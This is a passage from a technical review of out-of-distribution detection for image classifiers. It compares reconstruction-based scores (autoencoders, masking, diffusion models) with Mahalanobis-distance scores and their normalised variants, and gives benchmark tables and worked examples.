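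A common explanation is that the autoencoder learns to copy any input. Yoon and colleagues observed this in a network that encoded two-dimensional data as three numbers and copied almost every point in the plane. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that a short enough code prevents such copying. In their networks, a layer of $D$ numbers feeds into a code of $d$ numbers, which another layer expands back to $D$. For the network to copy every possible vector, the product of the two weight matrices would have to be the identity. This imposes $D^2$ equations on $2Dd$ weights, and Cai and colleagues conclude that it is impossible when $d < D/2$. It is in fact impossible whenever $d < D$, for the simpler reason that the product has rank at most $d$ and the identity has rank $D$.

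An autoencoder that cannot simply copy its input can still reconstruct unknown images well. Bouman and Heskes chose a code of two numbers to rule out copying, but their network still reconstructed non-digits. One of Yoon and colleagues' digit autoencoders reconstructed black images and characters from other alphabets but failed on a picture of a shirt, so it was not copying everything.

Cai and colleagues also found that their networks reconstructed some abnormal regions despite a short code. They attribute this to the code being able to hold more information than normal images contain, which lets it describe a lesion too. Shortening the code from 128 numbers to four raised the AUROC for abnormal chest X-rays from 0.605 to 0.729 on one dataset and from 0.486 to 0.613 on another. For brain scans, which vary more between healthy people, the best lengths were 32 numbers for one dataset and 16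 for the other. A one-number code gave an AUROC of only 0.366 on one of these brain datasets.

Cai and colleagues had to use abnormal test images to find these lengths, which they acknowledge is undesirable. Their unknown inputs were otherwise normal images with lesions, a much smaller change than a new kind of object.

Even a code with no spare capacity may describe unknown images well if they consist of the same parts as known ones. Bouman and Heskes trace this explanation to work on variational autoencoders, which suggested that the low-level features of known and unknown images are highly correlated. Yoon and colleagues explain their digit results similarly, noting that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. The AUROC for a held-out 9 was indeed only 0.537. But shared strokes cannot fully explain why the network reconstructed 1s better than the digits it was trained on.

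Zhou (2022), in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blames weak activations. Within one linear region of a ReLU autoencoder, the triangle inequality gives

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert \le \lVert I - \Gamma \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert + \lVert B \rVert$$

so an input with small values cannot have a very large error. When the autoencoder works on a classifier's features instead of pixels, this becomes a problem because classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images. The bound is only an upper limit, and large features can also have small errors, but the experiments strongly support Zhou's account. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the error on features had an AUROC of 0.075 for cropped LSUN scenes. Dividing the error by the length of the feature vector raised it to 0.981.

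This explanation works less well for pixels. It fits black images, and possibly the digit 1, whose stroke covers few pixels. But the autoencoders reconstructed plain grey images best of all, and those are not necessarily darker than photographs.

### Plain unknown images and detailed known ones

Grey images, house numbers and 1s are simpler than most of the known images in the same test. Reconstruction error depends partly on how much detail an image contains, because a short code loses more from a detailed image than from a plain one.

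In the linear case, unknown inputs can have a lower average reconstruction error than known ones. Suppose PCA discards one direction, in which known inputs have a variance of 0.25 and unknown inputs have the same mean but a variance of 0.04. The average error is then 0.25 for known inputs and 0.04 for unknown ones. A threshold of 0.96 accepts 95% of known inputs and practically all unknown ones.

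Lowering the threshold does not fix this, because a threshold low enough to reject a grey square would also reject nearly every known photograph. The system therefore rejects some detailed known images and accepts some plain unknown ones.

### Memory modules and normalised autoencoders

A memory module, as in MemAE, stores typical patterns from the training images and uses them as the decoder's input. The decoder should then produce something resembling the training images even when the input image is unfamiliar. Yoon and colleagues point out that a network limited to stored patterns may also reconstruct new images of the known classes badly. Bouman and Heskes add that the module makes training considerably more complicated.

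MemAE had mixed results in Cai and colleagues' medical tests. With a code of 16 numbers, it raised the AUROC slightly on the two X-ray datasets (from 0.675 to 0.696 and from 0.564 to 0.569) but lowered it on the two brain-scan datasets (from 0.859 to 0.826 and from 0.826 to 0.639). An ordinary autoencoder with the best code length beat MemAE on all four datasets, but Cai and colleagues chose that length using the test results and left MemAE's at 16.

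The normalised autoencoder is instead trained to have a high reconstruction error on samples from its own distribution. If the network starts to reconstruct grey squares well, they should appear among those samples, and training would then raise their error.

The method depends on finding those low-error samples. A standard sampler starts from an image and repeatedly changes its pixels, with some randomness, in the direction that reduces the error. If it starts from training images and takes few steps, it never reaches low-error regions far from them. Yoon and colleagues first search among the latent codes, then decode the result and continue the search in pixel space. This works because images that the network reconstructs well usually lie close to an image its decoder can produce. In the tests with one digit held out, their sampler gave an average AUROC of 0.955. Two standard samplers gave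 0.679 and 0.682, about the same as the ordinary autoencoder's 0.677.

The extra computation is mainly in training, which runs two sampling processes at every step. Scoring a new image takes no more computation than with an ordinary autoencoder. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the network had to be trained as an ordinary autoencoder first to get good results. Yoon and colleagues tuned the settings on unknown images from other datasets, such as plain grey images for the digit tests.

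A model that defines a probability can still fail to detect unknown images. In the same experiments, a variational autoencoder scored by reconstruction error had an average AUROC of 0.839 on held-out digits. With CIFAR-10 as known and SVHN as unknown, its AUROC was 0.191 by reconstruction error and 0.185 by likelihood. Yoon and colleagues consider the reason still unclear.

In the linear case, normalised training turns the reconstruction error into a Gaussian score. Suppose the data have mean zero, the encoder multiplies by a matrix $W$ and the decoder by its transpose. The error is then

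$$S(x) = x^\top (I - W^\top W)^2 x$$

and $e^{-S(x)}/\Omega$ is a Gaussian density. Yoon and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, maximum likelihood gives this Gaussian the covariance of the data. The error then equals half the Mahalanobis distance. Unlike an ordinary linear autoencoder, the normalised one leaves some error in every direction, so distant inputs stand out.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

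In semantic reconstruction, Zhou rebuilds the features of a trained classifier instead of the image, because the features omit much of the detail that makes pixels hard to reconstruct. A linear layer maps the features to a logit for each known class, and a softmax converts the logits to probabilities. One small decoder rebuilds the features from the logits and another rebuilds the logits from the probabilities, so each has to recover only what was lost in a single step.

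The score combines both errors with the largest softmax probability, so it is not purely a reconstruction score. It divides each error by the length of the vector the decoder was meant to rebuild. Suppose a known image has features of length 10 and an error of 2, and an unknown image has features of length 4 and an error of 1.2. Ranking by plain error would wrongly treat the known image as less familiar, but the normalised errors are 0.2 for the known image and 0.3 for the unknown one.

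Zhou started from an existing pixel-based autoencoder and changed one component at a time, using CIFAR-100 as the known data and a Wide ResNet as the classifier. The table shows results averaged over five unknown datasets of cropped or shrunken photographs.

| Version | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on pixels | 0.863 | 45.9% |
| Error on features | 0.574 | 82.1% |
| with normalised distance | 0.965 | 15.4% |
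| with softmax encoder and confidence term | 0.972 | 13.0% |
| with two decoders | 0.911 | 1.6% |
| with a correction to keep scores above zero | 0.986 | 5.3% |

Normalising the distance improved detection far more than any other change. Replacing pixels with features without normalising the distance made detection much worse. Müller and Hein's rescaling of features had a similarly large effect on the Mahalanobis distance.

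The last two rows show why a single measure can mislead. The final score is a product of three numbers between zero and one, and without the correction it can fall almost to zero even for known images. This lowers the AUROC but gives an excellent FPR95. The FPR95 of 0.2% on cropped Tiny ImageNet in Zhou's abstract comes from the version without the correction. With the correction, the FPR95 is 1.5% and the AUROC rises from 0.913 to 0.994.

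Semantic reconstruction works best when the classifier is very confident on known images. Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, to increase that confidence. The Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell only from 78% to 77%, but a DenseNet's fell from 77% to 72%. The DenseNet also benefited less. On shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, its FPR95 was 14.8%, compared with 6.7% for a competitor, Generalized ODIN. The Wide ResNet's was 6.6%, compared with 18.7% for the best competitor with a reported result.

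In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) also attribute the problem to the scoring. They train a small autoencoder on the features of large pretrained networks for medical images. They argue that such autoencoders reconstruct features well enough, but that the usual reconstruction error weights all directions equally. They instead score each image by the Mahalanobis distance of the residual, the difference between its features and their reconstruction. They report better results than confidence, distance and reconstruction baselines across three types of medical imaging.

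### Predicting hidden parts of an image

An ordinary autoencoder receives every pixel it has to rebuild, but a masked-image model receives only part of the image and predicts the rest, so it cannot copy the hidden part. The prediction error on that part can serve as the score.

In masked prediction, the proportion of an image that is hidden matters because neighbouring patches are usually similar. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), which applies the method to unfamiliar driving footage, explains that a model can fill small gaps by interpolating from nearby patches. Hiding about 75% of the patches removes enough of this redundancy that the model has to use the wider scene.

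The position of the masks also matters. Jewell (2021), in *One-Class Learned Encoder-Decoder Network with Adversarial Context Masking for Novelty Detection*, argues that random masks often miss the important structures. Jewell trained a second network to place masks where they most increased the reconstruction error, and reported better detection than leading methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. A drawback is that this second network must be trained in competition with the first.

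Newer methods use more than one mask. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026), a method for authenticating printed security patterns, uses two checkerboard masks, each hiding the squares that the other leaves visible. The score counts errors only on hidden pixels. *Masked Diffusion Modeling for Anomaly Detection* (2026) averages over many random masks and several masking levels. Its score measures how improbable the true hidden values are under the model's prediction, rather than their distance from a single guess.

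Masking makes copying harder, but it probably does little to stop a model from reconstructing plain images well. A model can predict a hidden patch of a grey square from any visible patch, whether or not it trained on grey squares.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. For a known image $x$, training mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and adjusts a network $D$ to recover the original. The same error can serve as a score for a new image:

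$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D(\alpha x + \beta\epsilon) - x \rVert^2$$

The average is over random noise and usually over several noise levels, which set $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Noise plays the role of the bottleneck. With little noise, the network has to change almost nothing, but with heavy noise it has to fill in most of the image from what it learned in training.

A powerful diffusion model can still reconstruct unknown images well. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as the score. This score detected textures very poorly but did reasonably well on the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist. The model often reconstructed noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on the texture dataset. In the ViM experiments, by contrast, the residual of a classifier's features detected textures very well and iNaturalist images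 poorly. Apparently, textures produce unusual features in a classifier trained on objects but consist of local patterns that a diffusion model can easily restore.

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, derive when the error ranks unknown images as more familiar than known ones. Let $U_{\text{known}}$ be the average error on known images of the best possible denoiser for them, and $U_{\text{unknown}}$ the average error on unknown images of the best possible denoiser for *those*. Let $M$ be the average squared difference between the outputs of the two denoisers on noisy unknown images. When the denoiser for known images scores both groups,

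$$\text{error}_{\text{unknown}} - \text{error}_{\text{known}} = (U_{\text{unknown}} - U_{\text{known}}) + M$$

The derivation splits the error on an unknown image into the error of its own best denoiser and the difference between the two denoisers. The cross term averages to zero because the best denoiser predicts the mean of all the images that could have produced the noisy one.

$M$, which is never negative, measures the mismatch that a detector is meant to detect. The term in brackets measures only which images are easier to restore. If $U_{\text{known}}$ is 10, $U_{\text{unknown}}$ is 4 and $M$ is 2, unknown images have an average error of 6, so they look more familiar than known ones.

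Javid and colleagues estimated these terms with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the known data and SVHN as the unknown data, training an extra denoiser on SVHN. The SVHN house numbers were easier to restore than the known images, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. This is the most direct evidence that reconstruction error fails to detect plain unknown images because they are easy to restore, though it covers only the two pairs of datasets where the reversal was strongest.

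Unknown inputs that lie between clusters of known data can have low error for a similar reason. Suppose known data lie at −1 and 1, and an unknown input lies at 0. Under heavy noise, the denoiser cannot distinguish inputs from the two known positions, so it predicts roughly 0. The unknown input then has almost no error, while known inputs have an error of about 1. With less noise, the denoiser can distinguish the two positions, and the unknown input has the higher error again.

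DUO therefore adds a measure of sensitivity. Around 0 in this example, a slight change to the noisy input can move the prediction towards −1 or 1, so the output is very sensitive there even though the error is small. In a real network, DUO changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how much the features in one layer of the denoiser change. It uses an intermediate layer because the output often changes less. Developers choose the layer and the weight of each signal using only known images.

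The comparison below covers three other diffusion methods. DDPM-OOD uses reconstruction errors at many noise levels, LMD uses a diffusion model to fill in hidden parts of the image, and EigenScore measures how uncertain the denoiser's prediction is. The average is over 12 dataset pairs, and the times are for one image on an A100 GPU.

| Known / unknown | DDPM-OOD | LMD | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
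| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 / CelebA | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| Average AUROC | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.838 | 0.897 |
| Seconds per image | 3.62 | 190.85 | 9.48 | 0.28 |

DDPM-OOD detected SVHN well even though plain reconstruction error is lower for SVHN than for the known images, so how a method combines noise levels evidently matters. It had difficulty with near unknowns, and did no better than chance when CIFAR-100 was the known data and CIFAR-10 the unknown. Filling in hidden parts of an image gave a lower average than adding noise and took about 50 times as long. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) also describes the many steps of diffusion reconstruction as a practical obstacle in clinics.

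DUO had the best average AUROC and was much faster than the other three methods. With small ImageNet pictures as the known data and SVHN and textures as the unknown, it averaged 0.882, against 0.732 for EigenScore. Javid and colleagues note that DUO needs a diffusion model trained on the known images, which can take a lot of compute or be impossible when there are few of them. DUO barely beat chance with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CelebA faces as the unknown. DiffPath, which uses the path between an image and pure noise, reached 0.887 on that pair, but only 0.328 on the same faces when SVHN was the known data.

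## Whether the features of a class are Gaussian

Autoencoders tend to reconstruct plain images too well to flag them as unknown, and the Mahalanobis distance on classifier features can also miss them. Müller and Hein trace this second failure to known images whose features violate the score's assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share the same covariance.

The main example is SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet with 87.1% accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% on unknown images from NINCO, a set of photographs whose developers removed everything that belongs to an ImageNet class. The FPR95 was only 31.3% on another vision transformer, which had a lower accuracy of 84.5% and was trained with "augreg", a tuned combination of image alterations and regularisation.

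### Why Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length

The squared length of a feature vector is a sum with one term per feature. If the vector is Gaussian and its variance is spread over many directions, the random variation in these terms largely cancels out. Müller and Hein state this as a lemma. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the formulas simplify to

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\phi\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert\mu\rVert^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(2\lambda_i^2 + 4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

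where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\mu_i$ is the component of the mean in that direction.

SwinV2-B has 1,024 features. If they were independent and Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of the feature vector would average 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. The length itself would average about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, or roughly 2% of the average. With only two such features, the standard deviation would be about 52% of the average length.

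The cancellation fails if most of the variance lies in a few directions, so the number of features alone does not determine how much lengths should vary. Müller and Hein therefore sampled vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features, so that the samples had the same variances as the features. Within each class, the samples varied little in length, but the real feature vectors varied much more, with a long tail of extreme values.

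The average length also differed more between the real classes than between the simulated ones. The simulation used the real class means, so most of this extra difference must come from some classes having more total variance than others. That contradicts the assumption that all classes share the same covariance.

### Quantile plots and the covariance mismatch

A quantile plot checks whether a class's features are Gaussian in one direction at a time. Müller and Hein subtracted the class mean from each training image's features, took the component in one direction and divided it by its standard deviation. They plotted the quantiles of these values against those of a standard Gaussian. In a standard Gaussian, 99.9% of values lie below 3.09. If the same quantile of the data is 5, the plot rises above the diagonal there, which indicates a heavy tail.

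The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had much heavier tails than a Gaussian in all three directions plotted, while those of the augreg transformer were close to Gaussian. However, each plot pools the images of all classes, and pooling Gaussian classes with different variances also produces heavy tails. The plots show that the fitted model is wrong, but not which of its assumptions fails. The variation in feature vector length within single classes is better evidence against the Gaussian shape.

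To measure the covariance mismatch directly, Müller and Hein compared the covariance $\Sigma_k$ of each class with the shared one:

$$A_k = \Sigma^{-1/2}(\Sigma_k - \Sigma)\Sigma^{-1/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_u\big[(u^\top A_k u)^2\big] = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(A_k^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A_k)^2}{d(d+2)}$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ on both sides rescales the features so that the shared variance is 1 in every direction. For a random direction $u$, $u^\top A_k u$ is then the relative amount by which the variance of class $k$ exceeds the shared variance. The measure is the average of the square of this amount over all directions and then over all classes. If every class had a variance 50% above or below the shared one in every direction, the measure would be 0.25.

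SwinV2-B scored 0.26, so its class variances typically differ from the shared variance by about 50%. The augreg transformer scored 0.05, a typical difference of about 22%. Sampling error cannot explain these values, because with over a thousand images per class it would add only about 0.002 if the features were Gaussian.

### Short feature vectors look familiar

On SwinV2-B, both known and unknown images had large Mahalanobis distances when their feature vectors were long and small distances when the vectors were short. Müller and Hein tested the effect of length by multiplying the features of the unknown NINCO images by a constant and leaving the known images unchanged. The detector rejected every unknown image when the features were doubled and accepted every one when they were halved or set to zero.

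Müller and Hein attribute the link between length and distance to the large differences in average length between classes. High dimension also contributes, and would even if the features were perfectly Gaussian. The squared distance of a training image from its own class mean averages 1,024, the number of features, because the features vary randomly in every direction. A vector of zeros has no such variation, so its distance is that of the origin from the nearest class mean. If that mean is 20 standard deviations from the origin, the squared distance is 400, and the zero vector looks more familiar than a typical known image. The detector accepts it because it rejects only high scores, even though almost no known image would score as low as 400.

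This explains why the Mahalanobis distance can accept images of a single colour, which often produce weak activations throughout the network and therefore short feature vectors. An earlier benchmark has 17 simple tests made of synthetic images, such as noise and plain colours, and a detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. The Mahalanobis distance failed 5 tests on ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional network, 10 on SwinV2-B and 14 on a transformer pretrained with CLIP.

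Unknown images do not always have short feature vectors. Zhou's explanation of low reconstruction errors relied on classifiers producing smaller features for unfamiliar images. But Müller and Hein found that natural unknown images, such as those in NINCO, often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images, while synthetic noise usually had shorter ones.

### Dividing each vector by its length

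Their repair, Mahalanobis++, replaces each feature vector by

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

before fitting the class means and covariance, and again before scoring a new image. Only the direction of the vector then matters. The method adds no setting to tune.

Suppose cats have a mean of (10, 0, 0) and dogs have a mean of (0, 20, 0). The third feature has a standard deviation of 1 for cats and 2 for dogs, which is a tenth of the length of each class's mean. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the shared variance of the third feature is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The table compares the third feature's contribution to the squared distance for an unknown image near the cats and for a known dog.

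| Image | Features | Before normalising | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, near the cats | (10, 0, 3) | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Known dog | (0, 20, 4) | 6.4 | 3.8 |

The unknown image is three standard deviations from the average cat, and the dog is two from the average dog. The shared variance is too large for cats and too small for dogs, so the original score ranks the dog as less familiar than the unknown image. Dividing each feature vector by its length gives the third feature a variance of about 0.01 in both classes, and the ranking is then correct.

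On SwinV2-B, normalisation moved the quantile plots closer to the diagonal and reduced the covariance mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. The network no longer failed any of the 17 simple tests, and the other two networks also failed none. On the augreg transformer, the mismatch stayed at 0.05.

Normalisation also spread SwinV2-B's false rejections of known images more evenly across classes. At the 95% threshold, the plain distance rejected known images from 634 of the 1,000 classes, and the normalised distance from 728. If rejections were equally likely in every class, they would affect about 900 classes, so the shared covariance still fits some classes better than others.

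### Results on 44 networks

Müller and Hein then tested 44 publicly available ImageNet networks on five unknown datasets. The table gives the average FPR95 over all the networks. The near datasets are NINCO and SSB-Hard, a set of classes chosen to resemble those of ImageNet.

| Score | All five datasets | Near datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 65.6% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% |
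| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9% | 52.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9% | 53.3% |

The Mahalanobis distance was slightly worse than ViM without normalisation, but normalisation made it the best of the tested scores on 30 of the 44 networks. After normalisation, subtracting the background distance no longer helped on average. The detector still accepted more than half of the near unknowns.

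The largest improvement was on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, where FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Contrastive training usually scales vectors to length one before comparing them, which presumably leaves their original lengths free to vary. But the simple energy score computed from the logits was almost as good on this network, at 47.3%.

Normalisation made detection slightly worse on three networks. Two were augreg transformers, on which FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9%. Müller and Hein explain that these networks already have nearly Gaussian features of similar length, which left little for normalisation to correct. They do not know why augreg training has this effect, but it depends on more than the initial training. A network fine-tuned from the same starting point, with a different learning rate and different image alterations, had an FPR95 of 54.2%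 without normalisation and 38.2% with it. That network was slightly more accurate on the known classes than its augreg counterpart (85.1% against 84.5%).

Normalisation raised the average FPR95 of the third network, an ordinary ResNet-50, from 49.5% to 52.0%. FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near unknowns but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far ones. The length of the feature vectors, which normalisation discards, had apparently helped to identify far unknowns.

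Normalisation also helped on CIFAR-100, where it reduced the average FPR95 across eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%. Müller and Hein describe the differences as smaller than on ImageNet and suggest that the distance's problems are less severe at a smaller scale. The largest single improvement was smaller than on ImageNet, at about 14 percentage points, but the average improvement was slightly larger, at 8.4 points compared with 7.6.

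### A better fit does not always mean better detection

For most of the networks that Müller and Hein examined closely, normalisation improved both the Gaussian fit and detection. But normalisation also removes feature length as a source of error, so the experiments cannot show how much of the gain comes from the better fit. The link between fit and detection is less clear when comparing different networks. The table combines Müller and Hein's measurements of covariance mismatch with the average FPR95 on the five unknown datasets.

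| Network | Mismatch, plain | Mismatch, normalised | FPR95, plain | FPR95, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| EVA02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 25.5% | 21.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 0.17 | 0.11 | 33.6% | 24.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B, trained on ImageNet only | 0.22 | 0.12 | 54.2% | 44.6% |
| ViT-B, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 25.7% | 28.3% |

The two ConvNeXt networks have the same architecture and almost the same mismatch after normalisation, but FPR95 is 20 points higher for the one trained without the extra data. EVA02-B, another vision transformer, has nearly three times the mismatch of the augreg transformer but a lower FPR95 after normalisation. A network whose features fit a Gaussian less well can therefore be better at detecting unknown images. The fit describes only known images, and how the network handles unknown ones matters at least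 as much.

### Tuning how much length matters

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of known features that predict how well the Mahalanobis distance will work, and combined two of them. The local dimension $m$ is roughly the number of directions in which a feature vector's 50 nearest neighbours spread out. The slope $s$ measures how quickly the logarithm of the within-class variance falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Across large pretrained networks, detection tended to be better when the product $m|s|$ was lower.

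They also turned normalisation into an adjustable setting by dividing each vector by a power of its length:

$$\phi_\beta(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^{\beta}}$$

The new length is the old one raised to the power $1-\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, lengths of 100 and 25 become 10 and 5, so their ratio shrinks from 4 to 2. Negative values of $\beta$ exaggerate the differences in length. The best $\beta$ varied widely between networks and unknown datasets, and was sometimes negative.

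Part of the reason is that the distance is a product of two quantities. If $\delta$ is the deviation from the class mean and $p_i$ is the share of its squared length in direction $i$, then

$$D = \lVert\delta\rVert^2 \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}$$

Janiak and colleagues found that the two factors usually vary in opposite directions among known images, which keeps the distances more uniform than either factor alone would suggest. Changing the lengths can disturb this balance. As $\beta$ increased, the distances for known images, measured on a logarithmic scale, varied more on one vision transformer and less on two other networks.

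To choose $\beta$ without unknown images, they computed $m|s|$ for values of $\beta$ between −2 and 2 and picked the clearest turning point of the curve. On most networks this is a maximum, which seems odd because networks with a lower $m|s|$ tend to detect unknown images better. They note that this relationship between networks need not hold within one network, but the rule is still more empirical than derived from the theory.

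On 12 ImageNet transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with the plain distance, 36.0% with full normalisation and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. The average gain over full normalisation is small, but on two of the transformers full normalisation raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% and from 25.3% to 28.2%, while the chosen $\beta$ gave 35.8% and 25.3%.

### Which networks suit the normalised distance

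*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compares 22 scores on small convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a 20-class version of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as known data. Its main measure is the share of inputs that a system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over thresholds. Normalising improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional networks and 61% on the transformers. Yet the normalised distance was rarely among the scores statistically tied for best. On the transformers, reconstruction errors and residuals computed from the features were among them more often.

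The results were different when ImageNet was the known data. Across 47 networks and eight unknown datasets, the normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other, and the plain distance was best in 6%. Normalising the distance improved detection in 83% of cases.

The same study tested whether developers can use the geometry of known features to choose a score. It measured this geometry by the degree of neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained classifiers to pull each class's features towards the class mean and to spread the means out at equal angles. A predictor trained on one type of convolutional network used eight such measurements to recommend a shortlist of about eight scores. On another convolutional architecture, the best score on the shortlist came much closer to the best available score than any single fixed score did. On the ImageNet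 networks, however, random shortlists of the same size were almost as good. Geometry therefore seems useful for choosing a score mainly when the predictor was trained on a closely related network.

### MahaVar: using the distances to all classes

The Mahalanobis score uses only the distance to the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that known images tend to be close to one class and far from all the others, whereas unknown images have more even distances. Their score subtracts the variance of the distances over the classes, after normalising the features:

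$$S(x) = \min_k D_k(x) - \alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_k\big[D_k(x)\big]$$

Suppose a known image has distances of 10, 90, 90 and 90 to four classes, and an unknown image has distances of 10, 40, 40 and 40. The nearest distance is the same for both, but the variance is 1,200 for the known image and about 169 for the unknown one, so MahaVar gives the unknown image the higher score.

Kim and Yoon justify the extra term with neural collapse. They prove that known images have a larger variance than unknown images if the classes are compact, their means lie at equal angles, and the features of the unknown image are nearly perpendicular to every class mean. Near unknowns may well violate the last condition. Equal angles between 1,000 class means also require at least 999 features, but ViT-B has only 768. The improvement in AUROC was smaller on ViT-B (0.003) than on ResNet-50 and Swin-B (0.012 each), though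 three networks are too few to establish a pattern.

The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet as the known data, averaged over five unknown datasets. SCALE rescales the features by an amount that depends on their largest values, then computes a score from the logits.

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 68.1% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 66.4% |
| SCALE | 38.3% | 87.6% | 72.4% | 66.1% |
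| ViM | 57.7% | 55.8% | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.9% | 56.3% | 48.4% | 62.9% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 45.1% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 47.4% |
| MahaVar | 41.3% | 44.5% | 48.5% | 44.7% |

MahaVar had the best average, although SCALE was better on ResNet-50. Normalisation made a much larger difference than the variance term. It nearly halved FPR95 on this ResNet-50, but had slightly raised the average on the ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested. The two networks have the same architecture but different trained weights, so architecture alone does not determine whether normalisation will help.

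With CIFAR-100 as the known data and a ResNet-18, the FPR95 was 90.7% for the plain distance, 70.3% for the normalised distance and 68.0% for MahaVar. On CIFAR-10, MahaVar's AUROC of 0.911 was slightly below the 0.918 of a nearest-neighbour score. The variance alone had an average AUROC of 0.599 on ImageNet, so it is useful only as a supplement.

Unlike Mahalanobis++, MahaVar also requires a developer to choose $\alpha$. Kim and Yoon chose it using unknown validation images. For ImageNet, these came from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the five test datasets. A version that uses a ratio and has no $\alpha$ did slightly better on ResNet-50, with an FPR95 of 40.0%, so the tuning may not be essential.

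### The best results so far

Müller and Hein obtained the lowest average FPR95 in these studies, 17.7%, with the normalised distance on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer with 90.1% accuracy on ImageNet. This result is mostly due to the network, since the plain distance reached 19.7% and ViM 18.0%. On near unknowns, ViM was slightly better than the normalised distance, with 28.1% against 28.7%. Normalisation helped much more on ConvNeXtV2-L, where it reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 34.6% to 18.4%, the lowest on that dataset. Kim and Yoon's ImageNet comparison includes neither network, so it is unclear whether the variance term would improve on these figures.

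## When feature density does not separate known from unknown

Finally, the Gaussian score assumes that unknown images rarely have features close to the mean of a known class. Li and colleagues see no reason to expect this, because a classifier learns only what helps it tell its own classes apart. If fur is enough to distinguish cats from airplanes and trucks, training does not reward a feature that distinguishes cats from dogs.

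A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) labelled 95% of the test images from those classes correctly. With dogs as the unknown class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. In a plot of the first two principal components, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped the cats' features.

This is close to the hardest possible case. An ImageNet classifier has to separate over a hundred dog breeds, so it needs much finer features than a classifier with three classes. A low AUROC also does not prove that known and unknown images have the same features, because a distance can miss a difference that the features contain. Classifiers may retain more information than they use. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in the final layer suppress features that would help to recognise unknown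 images. Their method uses the features from before and after this weighting, and they found that both contribute to detection.

### Indistinguishable features and irrelevant directions

Li and colleagues therefore sorted the errors of the Mahalanobis distance by cause. They used four networks trained on ImageNet (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three sets of unknown images: textures, plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn from ImageNet categories outside the usual 1,000.

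For the first cause, indistinguishable features, they trained a linear classifier to tell the features of known inputs from those of unknown inputs and tested it on held-out images of both kinds. They measured how much the features overlap as 1 minus the classifier's AUROC.

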